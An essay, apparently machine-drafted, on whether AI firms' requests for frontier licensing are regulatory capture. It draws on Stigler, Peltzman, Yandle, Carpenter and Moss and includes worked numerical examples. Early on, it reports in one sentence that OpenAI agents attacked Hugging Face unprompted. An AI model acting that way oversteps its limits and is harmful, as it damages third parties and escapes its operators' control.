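# Industries That Asked to Be Licensed: What Radio, Aviation and Other Precedents Show About AI Capture Claims

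## The capture charge and the kinds of license it refers to

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This can happen while legislators write a rule or years later, while an agency administers it. Much of the American evidence comes from licensing. Critics say that in radio, aviation and trades such as barbering, the firms already in the market (incumbents) backed rules that let the government decide which new firms (entrants) could join them. Since 2023, critics have made the same charge against the heads of AI companies, who have asked the US government to oversee the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models. The strongest version of that request is frontier AI licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to train or release such a model.

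In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI work above some threshold of capability, with the power to revoke the license of a developer that fell short of its safety standards.

### The exchange of September 2026

The charge in its present form dates from a weekend in September 2026. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards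 and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Under pacing as he defined it, companies can keep training models but must take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators must confirm that they have.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of the other frontier companies. He also wanted Congress to mandate transparency and third-party audits. He asked the federal government to mediate, or at least enable, the companies' talks about how fast each will move, since such talks between competitors risk breaking antitrust law.

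David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, answered within a day. In a post that Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop asking for anything in return. He said they didn't need an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". He said they also didn't need an approval process that "supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products do. If the companies insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, he would see it as another attempt at regulatory capture.

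The post makes two accusations, cartel and capture, which require different proof. A cartel is an agreement among competitors to restrict output or keep prices up, and it can exist without a regulator, while capture requires one. The cartel question was already a legal issue. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and news of an antitrust suit came nine days after Amodei's essay. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claimed that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. A court could rule for those plaintiffs without learning whether a licensing agency would be captured.

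In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson gave two historical precedents. The first was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once controlled entry to the airline business. He wrote that it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The second was the Affordable Care Act, which required Americans to buy health insurance after insurers had helped shape the law. That may also be capture, but it guaranteed insurers customers and has little to do with who may enter a market, so the Board is the closer precedent for licensing.

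Erickson also argued that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can afford and a startup cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, so a $10 million audit would take about 0.015% of it. The same audit would take half the revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales. Erickson expected a federal approval process based on model size to let Anthropic through and stop the startups. He thought Meta was the most exposed competitor, since its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

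Amodei had answered this argument a month earlier. In a post that Kahn describes, he said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to cutting-edge models. If the exemptions work as he says, the startup in the example never pays for the audit. The exemptions help less for a firm like Meta, which is large enough to fall under the rule but is still trying to catch up.

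Some critics who suspect the companies still want AI regulated. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, considers it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but propose a structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's remarks about a commercial race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. Even Sacks, in a Bloomberg interview on 14 September that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 summarized in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), called transparency and audit standards a good idea so long as the auditors had no ties to any AI company. He doubts that this is true of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named. Much of the quarrel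 is therefore over who would write the rules and staff the audits.

### Permissions of different kinds

The word "license" covers several arrangements that affect competitors very differently. How well the Civil Aeronautics Board serves as a precedent depends on which of them the companies are asking for.

A license is generally permission from the state to do something the law otherwise forbids. A bar, for example, needs one to sell liquor. Registration is less restrictive. A shop registers for sales tax by filing a form, and the tax office cannot refuse it because the owner seems incompetent or the street already has enough shops.

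Safety certification goes to any applicant whose product, staff or operation meets a stated standard, no matter how many others already hold it. A driving examiner, for example, can fail someone who cannot park, but cannot fail a good driver because the town already has plenty of drivers.

An authority grants or refuses an economic entry license based on whether the market needs another supplier, regardless of the applicant's competence. In a city that caps its taxis, a driver must own or rent one of a limited number of medallions to pick up passengers on the street, however good the driver's record is.

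Because the cap keeps competitors away, medallion owners can earn more than they would in an open market. Economists call the excess a rent, and the medallion's price gives a rough measure of it. If a medallion brings its owner $20,000 a year above the competitive return, and investors want 5% on their money, a buyer who expects the cap to last will pay up to $20,000 / 0.05, or $400,000. A buyer who pays that much earns only an ordinary return and stands to lose the full $400,000 if the city lifts the cap, so later owners have a strong reason to defend a rule they didn't help make.

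A grandfather clause exempts those already operating from a new requirement, or gives them the new license automatically. Owners of cars built before seat belts became compulsory can generally keep driving them without belts. In a licensed trade, a grandfather clause can mean that only newcomers have to take the exam.

In the taxi city, capture would mean that the fleet owners had packed the commission with their friends and that the commission refused every request for more medallions while passengers waited for cabs. Every part of the definition matters, so an industry's approval of regulation is not enough to show capture. Restaurant owners, for example, may welcome hygiene inspections because inspections reassure diners, even if the owners have no control over the inspectors.

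The two comparisons that Amodei's critics favor involve different kinds of license. Erickson's precedent, the Civil Aeronautics Board, issued economic entry licenses. Sacks's favorite comparison is to the Department of Motor Vehicles, and in August he said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI". But the DMV tests drivers and doesn't limit their number. Kahn reports that Sacks predicted an AI equivalent would cause long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap in the race with China. These are harms of delay, and they would affect incumbents too.

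In reply to Sacks's DMV comparison, Kahn writes that most people support licensing drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, even if the big chains find compliance easier. This seems right, but it has no bearing on the airline comparison, because a health inspector does not consider whether the city needs another restaurant.

In practice, a safety test with one examiner and a two-year queue works much like a quota, and so does a standard that only the incumbents' way of building the product can meet. Erickson's fixed-cost argument describes a similar effect, since a test that is too expensive for some competitors can keep them out even if no official limits their number.

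As written, the AI proposals are closer to the driving test. Altman's proposed agency would have licensed developers against safety standards. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory technical testing and audits of frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. None of these headings concerns whether the market needs another developer.

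An audit is effectively a license if the developer may not release a model that fails it. If the auditor only publishes the findings, the rule is closer to compulsory disclosure. The speed limits are harder to classify. A limit that binds only the leading developers would let the others catch up, while one that binds every developer could keep them all in their current positions, as a cartel would want.

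### The argument in four premises

Critics rarely set out the argument from precedent in full. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Incumbents in other industries asked the government to license them.
2. They asked because licensing would exclude rivals.
3. The licenses did exclude rivals, and the public was worse off.
4. Licensing frontier AI is like those cases in the respects that mattered.

The capture argument is supposed to show that the AI companies want to shut out their competitors and that a licensing law would do so at the public's expense. These conclusions rest on different premises. The prediction of harm depends only on the record of past licenses and the similarity between those cases and AI, so it would stand even if every executive who asked for a license had been sincere. The accusation about motive depends on claims about who asked for licenses and why, and it could be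 true even if the law served the public well.

Each premise also has its own kind of evidence. Evidence of who asked for a license comes from archival records such as hearing transcripts, trade association minutes, letters to officials and drafts of the bill. These records can show whether an industry lobbied for a rule or first fought it and came to support it late.

Motive is harder to establish, because firms that want to exclude rivals and firms that want safety both talk about safety in public. Private correspondence sometimes helps. Without it, critics rely on theory, especially George Stigler's 1971 account of regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply, or they infer the motive from who stood to gain. Vice President JD Vance made that inference about AI in February 2025 when, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he suggested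 that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. By October Sacks was stating it as fact, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

The evidence on exclusion and harm is mostly numerical. Researchers count how many firms applied for licenses and how many received them, and compare prices where a license was required with prices where it was not. High prices and few entrants do not prove harm on their own, however. The public interest theory, the main rival to Stigler's, holds that regulation exists to correct market failures such as dangers that buyers cannot see. On this view, a license that raises prices may still be worth having if it prevents enough accidents, so the test of harm has to include safety and quality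 as well as price.

Comparing AI licensing with an earlier precedent means comparing the rules and the markets and dangers they govern, including whether the license depends on need or competence, whether incumbents get it automatically, and whether buyers can judge the danger themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has drawn on the licensing of radio spectrum in arguing about AI. Radio frequencies interfere with one another and have to be rationed, but AI models have no obvious counterpart to a scarce frequency.

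A request, a motive and an effect must therefore each be proved separately, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. In the AI case, the requests are public. Altman made his before the Senate, and Amodei published his. The motive is in dispute, and the best-known document can be read either way. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel's organizer might say that, but so might an executive who thinks the danger is real and knows that a company that slows down alone will lose its customers to one that does not.

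The effect on entry could not be measured in November 2026, because Amodei was still outlining the legislation he wanted. Critics who predict that it would exclude new companies have to rely on evidence from other industries, so their argument depends heavily on whether airlines or driving tests are the right comparison.

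## Why an industry might want regulation: Stigler's theory and its successors

Critics who infer an AI company's motive from what a licensing law would be worth to it use a method that George Stigler set out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). For most of the twentieth century, economists had accepted the public interest theory of regulation. Stigler doubted it, partly because he and Claire Friedland had studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered their prices. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting puzzle of why regulation exists and lasts if it fails at its purpose.

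Stigler argued that industries want regulation and give politicians votes and resources in exchange for it. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry", which benefits most from how it is designed and run. He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them.

### What the state can offer

The state can lawfully force people to pay or obey, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways an industry might profit from that power.

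An industry can ask for money. By 1968 the domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in airmail subsidies, whether or not they carried mail.

An industry can ask the state to keep new competitors out. A new bank, for example, effectively needed federal deposit insurance to open, and Stigler reported that the agency that granted it had used this power to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. The finding came from his former student Sam Peltzman. Stigler resisted it at first because he then believed that regulation mostly had no effect. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he told Peltzman to come back in six months "with the right answer".

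An industry can ask the state to suppress substitutes, which people buy instead of its product, and encourage complements, which they buy along with it. In Stigler's example, butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

Finally, an industry can ask the state to fix prices, which may be useful even if it already controls entry. A licensed trucking company could add as many trucks as it liked, so without a fixed price the license holders might still compete their profits away.

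Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, and he used oil to explain why it would prefer this to cash. The United States then had quotas on imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products to Americans by at least $5 billion a year. He estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. The official reason for the quotas was national defense, since the country would need domestic oil in a war. But he argued that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits.

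His explanation was that the existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 refiners split $2.5 billion and get $25 million each. If the money attracts another 100 refiners, each gets only $12.5 million. Stigler thought the quotas spared the existing refiners this loss. A cash subsidy is more attractive in an industry that newcomers cannot easily enter. He thought the owners of domestic oil wells would have been just as happy with a cash payment or a tariff. The likely reason is that nobody can join them without land that has oil under it.

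### Why small groups win

The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of the roughly 200 million Americans of the time. Few people would study oil policy to save $25 a year, while a refiner had millions at stake. Stigler added that elections make this imbalance worse. A traveler chooses between the train and the plane for each trip, but he votes only every few years, and on every issue at once. A legislator who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and airport subsidies therefore cannot count on the votes of everyone who pays for them. But if he turns down ten large industries, all ten will work to replace him.

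A party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. It can give to campaigns, raise funds and employ party workers. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, so a company can reward a congressman by hiring his law firm. It would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

A few companies can also organize more easily than millions of customers can, since every customer benefits from a successful campaign whether or not he helped pay for it. Moot (2004), in *Economic Theories of Regulation and Electricity Restructuring*, gives the example of three producers in one state that have 100,000 workers and 5,000 local shareholders and sell to three million consumers. The producers know which rules raise their profits and can easily agree on what to ask for, but the consumers outnumber the workers and shareholders by almost 29 to one.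 The producers therefore have to use their money to win votes, which gets harder if an ambitious politician tells consumers what the rules are costing them.

The producers' advantage therefore depends on the public's inattention. AI licensing as a whole gets plenty of attention, but the exact level of training spending at which an exemption ends probably does not, and a company could gain a great deal from changing that level.

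Stigler also described three limits on what an industry can get. One is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and they use it to claim a larger share. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. The exemptions for smaller AI developers that Amodei describes fit this pattern, whatever his reasons for supporting them.

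Government procedure is also slow and costly. Stigler cited a finding that federal reviews made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. And politics gives powerful outsiders a say in how the industry is run. For example, small towns got television channels that a profit-maximizing industry would not have given them, and railroads had to keep running unprofitable lines.

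### The truck-weight test

To test the theory, Stigler looked at how heavy a truck each state allowed on its roads in the early 1930s. Trucks had begun to carry freight between cities, and the railroads fought them with state regulation. He expected three things to matter:

- **Trucks on farms**, per 1,000 of the agricultural population. Farmers were politically powerful and would want high limits.
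- **The average length of a railroad haul.** Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads with long hauls had less to fear from them.
- **The share of highways with a good surface.** Heavy trucks damage bad roads, and the public would object.

He then fitted the equation

weight limit = a + b(farm trucks) + c(length of rail haul) + d(good roads)

once for four-wheel trucks and once for six-wheel trucks. All three variables were statistically significant and worked in the direction he expected. States with more farm trucks, longer rail hauls or better roads allowed heavier trucks. His other statistical test, on the licensing of occupations, gave weaker results.

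But rail hauls may be long for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that states with higher weight limits may have had fewer people per square mile. In a thinly populated state, freight travels further to reach its customers and a heavy truck endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. The equation has no term for population density, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

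Stigler had more direct evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The railroads' interests explain that difference much better than population density does. But the evidence covers only two states, and it concerns an industry holding back a rival industry, which is somewhat different from a company trying to keep newcomers out of its own business.

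### Peltzman's regulator

In Stigler's account, one group in effect wins an auction for the state's help. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned this into a mathematical model and concluded that no group wins outright. His regulator wants the largest possible political majority. Higher profits win support from producers, but higher prices lose support among consumers. The regulator therefore raises the price until a further increase would lose as many votes as it gained.

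Here is an example with invented numbers. An industry makes no excess profit at the competitive price of $10, and its profit peaks at $100 million when the price is $20. Between those prices, its profit in millions of dollars is 100 − (20 − price)². The regulator gains 1,000 votes for each $1 million of profit and loses 4,000 for each $1 that the price rises above $10.

At $20 the regulator gains 100,000 votes and loses 40,000, for a net gain of 60,000. At $18 the industry still makes $96 million, so the regulator gains 96,000 votes and loses only 32,000, for a net gain of 64,000. Raising the price from $18 to $20 would earn the industry another $4 million, but the regulator would gain 4,000 votes and lose 8,000. The regulator therefore sets the price at $18, the best price under these assumptions, and the industry makes a little less than it would have as a private cartel.

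Some consumers may also benefit from regulation, because the regulator can win their support with a subsidized service. This helps explain the unprofitable railroad lines, which Stigler had treated as a limit on the industry's power.

The model also suggests which industries governments will regulate. A regulator has most to gain by raising prices in a competitive industry, such as trucking, or lowering them in a monopoly, such as the telephone system. It has less to gain in an industry with a few large firms, where prices are already between the competitive and monopoly levels. Peltzman thought fast-growing industries were attractive too, because they give the regulator more to share out. Under this model, frontier AI's fast growth makes regulation more likely, but its small number of leading firms makes it less likely.

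He acknowledged that the theory did not explain why governments had been so slow to regulate the many retail and manufacturing markets in which large numbers of firms compete.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In these models, nobody has to believe that the regulation is a good idea. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, included people who do. His example came from Prohibition and the "blue laws", which restricted Sunday trading. Baptists tended to support these laws because they believed that alcohol was evil, as a book review from the Independent Institute explains. Bootleggers profited from the laws because legal sellers had to close.

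The two groups did not need to cooperate. A politician who voted for the law could give the Baptists' reason in public and please both. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Yandle wrote that industry and labor want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses". He thought a carefully constructed rule could give them that protection while citizens believed the rule served only the public interest.

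Yandle later called this a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it does leave open whether the law is any good and how to tell the two groups apart. In the story they are different people, but an AI executive can believe that the technology is dangerous and also expect to profit from a rule against it.

### Raising rivals' costs

Unlike the bootleggers, who paid nothing for Sunday closing laws, a company that supports regulation of its own industry usually has to pay something. It may still benefit if its competitors have to pay more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls for this reason.

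A rule can also have this effect when nobody intended it. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford it far more easily than a small one. Conversable Economist makes the same point about the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US banking reform, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Erickson makes a similar argument about the fixed cost of AI audits.

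A short calculation shows when such a rule pays. Suppose that it would cost an incumbent C a year to comply. An entrant, if it came into the market, would take L a year from the incumbent's profit, and the rule deters that entrant with probability p. The incumbent can expect to save pL and spend C, so it gains if

pL > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is $20 million and L is $200 million. The incumbent then gains if p is above 10%. If p is 25%, it gains an average of $30 million a year ($50 million − $20 million). If p is 5%, it loses an average of $10 million a year.

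p includes only the difference the rule itself makes. If the entrant would have stayed out anyway because it could not get enough chips, the incumbent gains nothing from the $20 million it spent.

C and p depend heavily on the type of license. Under an economic entry license, an incumbent that already has permission may pay little more than its legal fees, while the authority can turn away nearly every newcomer, so C is small and p is close to 1. Under a safety test, the incumbent may have to spend heavily to comply, and competent rivals can still pass. An exemption for small developers brings p close to zero for a startup, though not for a company the size of Meta.

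The calculation also leaves out any benefit that doesn't come from excluding rivals. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost the incumbent $2 billion, the rule saves it an expected $20 million a year. That covers the whole cost of compliance even if the rule deters nobody. So a company's support for an expensive rule does not show that it wants to keep competitors out, though p can still be above zero when the company fears accidents.

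### Where the theory overreaches

The most common objection to Stigler is to the words "as a rule", since businesses often spend heavily to stop regulation. Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket (2021), gives the example of established drug companies, which fought the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 even though they stood to benefit from them. Carrigan and Coglianese think the phrase exaggerates the power of business, but they also defend Stigler against the most literal reading. He wrote elsewhere in the same article that a large industry doesn't always get what it wants, and his own truck example was a fight between two industries.

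Stigler tended to write about "the industry" as if its members all wanted the same thing, as Coglianese observes in *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation* (The Regulatory Review). That describes AI poorly, because a rule that suits Anthropic may hurt Meta.

Carrigan and Coglianese also object that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from the officials who run agencies. Legislators need votes and campaign money. Agency officials are not elected, but they have to deal with legislators and, every day, with the industry. A company can therefore lose in Congress and later win at the agency, or the reverse.

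Peltzman had come to a similar view by the theory's fiftieth anniversary. In the passages that Conversable Economist quotes, he says that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, but that once it exists they usually play a prominent part in what the agency does. If he is right, the AI companies that have asked for oversight are unusual. We can also learn rather little from their requests about whether an agency would stay independent of them, because companies that had fought the law could capture the agency too.

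Carpenter mainly objects to Stigler's method. In 1975 Stigler wrote that the truly intended effects of a policy "should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter calls this a mistake in logic, because a rule can favor older firms even if nobody designed it to. For example, a regulator has more data on companies it has dealt with for years and may reasonably trust their products sooner.

### The deregulation nobody expected

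In 1971, the year of Stigler's article, Peltzman was on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers and belonged to a committee that wanted to let railroads and trucking companies compete more freely. As he recalls in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, called a meeting to stop the plan. Ford told the committee that most of the 435 representatives had a few truckers and a branch of the Teamsters union in their districts, and the plan went no further. A few years later, as president, Ford told another economist on the council that he wanted a bill to deregulate transportation within 18 months. Within five years of that conversation, every item on the committee's old agenda was law.

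Stigler's theory explains the first half of this story very well, but the second half is harder to explain because the truckers and the Teamsters had not stopped lobbying. Peltzman thinks circumstances had changed. Inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was losing billions of dollars on a bankrupt railroad it had taken over.

Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, the United States removed much of its control over prices and entry in airlines, trucking, railroads and several other industries. Hardly any economist had predicted this. Peltzman (1989) acknowledged this in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, but argued that most of the cases still fit the theory. Producers defend regulation as long as it earns them rents. If outside competition or rising costs use up the rents, producers have no reason to keep paying for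 political support, and politicians have little left to distribute.

Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989) follows his argument through each industry. The railroads fit it best. Trucks had taken so much of their business that by the early 1970s regulation was costing them money, and they came to support deregulation. The airlines, which could not compete on price, had spent their rents on extra flights with empty seats. Stockbrokers were losing large clients, who had found ways to avoid the New York Stock Exchange's fixed fees by trading elsewhere. Banks were losing deposits because the law capped the interest they could pay.

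Long-distance telephone service fit the theory less well. Microwave transmission had allowed several companies to compete where one had seemed necessary, and Peltzman judged that the public interest theory explained the case better. The monopoly had justified regulation, which ended once the technical reason for the monopoly disappeared.

Two economists discussing the paper, Roger Noll and Michael Levine, also disputed some of the cases Peltzman counted as successes for the theory. They said the railroads had been losing money for years before deregulation, so the timing needed another explanation. They also argued that the benefits of regulation in airlines and telecommunications had been rising when it ended. If they were right about the airlines, the theory loses one of its main examples.

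Richard Posner complained in 1974, in a line that Moot quotes, that the theory was "so spongy that virtually any observations can be reconciled with it". Trucking deregulation is an exception. Unionized truck workers had a strong lobby and earned more than 30% above the competitive wage, a rent that was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry. Peltzman wrote that he knew of no way to reconcile their defeat with any current version of the theory.

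## What has to be shown before a license counts as captured

Showing that an industry captured a particular license requires evidence about that license, because a theory that fits almost any outcome cannot show it. Scholars have often accepted very little evidence. Many cite a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that this was one interested lawyer's prediction, which is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

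### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss count a shift toward the industry's interest as capture only if it is consistent or repeated and comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
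3. Show that the industry intended the shift and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Without the first step, "captured" may only mean that the speaker dislikes the policy. If the public interest in air travel is low fares, a limit on the number of airlines seems to work against it. If the public interest also includes regular flights to small towns, the limit is harder to judge. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between the two usual standards for the public interest, what democratic majorities repeatedly vote for and what economists' welfare calculations recommend. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing what an agency does with what its statute told it to do. This works for an agency that has drifted from its instructions, but it is much less useful if the industry shaped the statute, which is what critics fear from an AI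 licensing law.

An agency can also behave disgracefully without meeting the second requirement. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, describes Christopher Carrigan's chapter on the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. There were documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts between the agency's officials and the companies they regulated. But Carrigan found that the agency's preference for producing energy had broad public support, so the bribes don't show that the industry had turned the agency away from what the public wanted.

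The third requirement excludes honest mistakes. Carpenter and Moss call regulation captured only if at least part of the industry knowingly pushes it away from the public interest. If an AI company campaigned for a bad licensing law because it sincerely believed the law would serve the public, that would not count as capture, even if the law greatly harmed the public.

### Strong and weak capture

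Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely.

Suppose a license prevents $10 billion of accidents a year and costs $3 billion a year to run, for a net benefit of $7 billion. The industry then gets the rules changed so that customers pay $4 billion more a year. The license is still worth $3 billion a year to the public, so this is weak capture. If customers instead pay $9 billion more, the public loses $2 billion a year and the capture is strong.

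The distinction between weak and strong capture depends on the result. Capture is weak if the public benefits overall, even if officials serve only the industry's interests. Carpenter's ProMarket essay uses the words a little differently, calling capture strong if the industry effectively writes and runs the policy. The book's definition is more useful to a legislature because it bears directly on whether to repair a license or abolish it.

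Stigler and his followers worried about rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which the industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss suspect companies unite more easily behind lighter rules, which save them all money, than behind entry barriers, which hurt some of them. A captured AI agency might therefore approve everything the large developers submit, and counting new entrants would not reveal this.

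### What a request for regulation can show

Carpenter and Moss compare a plausible charge of capture to the case of a son who argued bitterly with his father a few days before the father was murdered. The police would want to question the son, but a jury could not convict him on the argument alone. A company's request for regulation similarly gives critics a reason to investigate, but companies with quite different motives might make the same request.

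Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco. One contributor to the book found it difficult to explain why the company would have preferred this outcome. Wallach thinks the preference is easy to explain, since regulation might have kept out new competitors.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a request should change our minds. Suppose that a firm either seeks protection from rivals or wants the danger controlled. Then

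posterior odds = prior odds × P(request if it seeks protection) / P(request if it wants the danger controlled).

Suppose the prior odds that a firm seeks protection, judged before it asks for a license, are even. Suppose also that a firm seeking protection would ask with probability 0.6, and a firm worried about the danger would ask with probability 0.4. The posterior odds are then 1 × 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or three to two, so the request raises the probability that the firm seeks protection from 50% to only 60%.

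The testimony does even less to settle an argument. A critic who was already 80% sure that the firm wanted protection moves to about 86% after hearing it, and an admirer who thought the chance was 20% moves to about 27%, so they are still nearly 60 percentage points apart.

These probabilities are invented, but there is reason to expect the real ones to be fairly close together, because a firm with either motive might not ask for a license. A firm that wants protection may decide that a license would cost too much, and a firm that fears an accident may distrust the government. Hearing the same executive repeat the request at ten hearings adds little evidence, because the motive behind the first request probably explains the other nine.

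We can learn more from the details a firm fights for. Suppose the firm lobbies to exempt its existing models from a test that every newcomer must pass. The exemption does nothing to control the danger, so a firm that cared mainly about danger would seldom lobby for it. If the probability of lobbying for it is 0.5 for a firm seeking protection and 0.05 for a firm concerned mainly with danger, the odds that this firm seeks protection rise tenfold, from 1.5 to 15, and the probability rises from 60% to about 94%.

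Now suppose the firm fights to keep an exemption for small developers, and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and the probability falls to 33%. This evidence would be weaker if the firm feared only rivals too large to use the exemption, such as Meta.

The most revealing evidence would be a firm's choice between two drafts that control the danger equally well but treat newcomers differently. It would also help to know what the firm asked for in private and which clauses it gave up first. Even if an executive wants both to control the danger and to keep out newcomers, as many probably do, this evidence shows which aim the executive gives priority to when they conflict.

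### How a neutral regulator can favor incumbents

Critics often infer intent from a regulation's results, as Stigler recommended. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that because every regulation redistributes income, a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) made the objection more precise with a mathematical model of approval regulation, in which nobody may sell a product until a regulator approves it. In the model, older and larger firms do better for two reasons, even when all firms have the same political influence and make equally good products.

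One is that the regulator knows them better. The regulator in the model resembles the FDA and has to decide when to stop studying a drug and approve it. Delay angers patients waiting for the drug. But approving a dangerous drug damages the regulator's reputation for protecting the public, and a later recall does not repair the damage. The regulator therefore keeps studying the drug as long as the information seems worth the wait.

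The regulator cannot observe the drug's true danger, μ. It can only watch harm accumulate in trials:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here X(t) is the harm observed by time t, z(t) is random noise, and σ measures how noisy the trials are. The regulator begins with an estimate of μ and some uncertainty about it, which we can call V (the variance of the estimate). After trials of length t, the remaining uncertainty is

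S(t) = 1 / (1/V + t/σ²).

The regulator approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls below a certain barrier. While S, the uncertainty in that estimate, is large, the barrier is low, because further trials could easily change the regulator's mind. As S shrinks, the barrier rises and approval gets easier. The regulator waits because it may learn something, and Carpenter does not assume that it dislikes uncertainty for its own sake.

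Some firms are more careful than others, so the danger of a drug depends partly on who makes it. The regulator is unsure about both the drug and the firm when the applicant is a newcomer, but mostly about the drug when the firm has already submitted dozens.

Suppose that each kind of uncertainty has a variance of 1, so that V is 2 for the newcomer and 1 for a firm the regulator knows perfectly. Suppose also that σ² is 1, with time measured in years, and that both drugs look safe enough for the regulator to approve each one once its S falls to 0.5. The known firm needs trials lasting 1/0.5 − 1/1 = 1 year, and the newcomer needs 1/0.5 − 1/2 = 1.5 years. The newcomer waits six months longer, even though the drugs may be equally safe and the regulator has favored neither firm.

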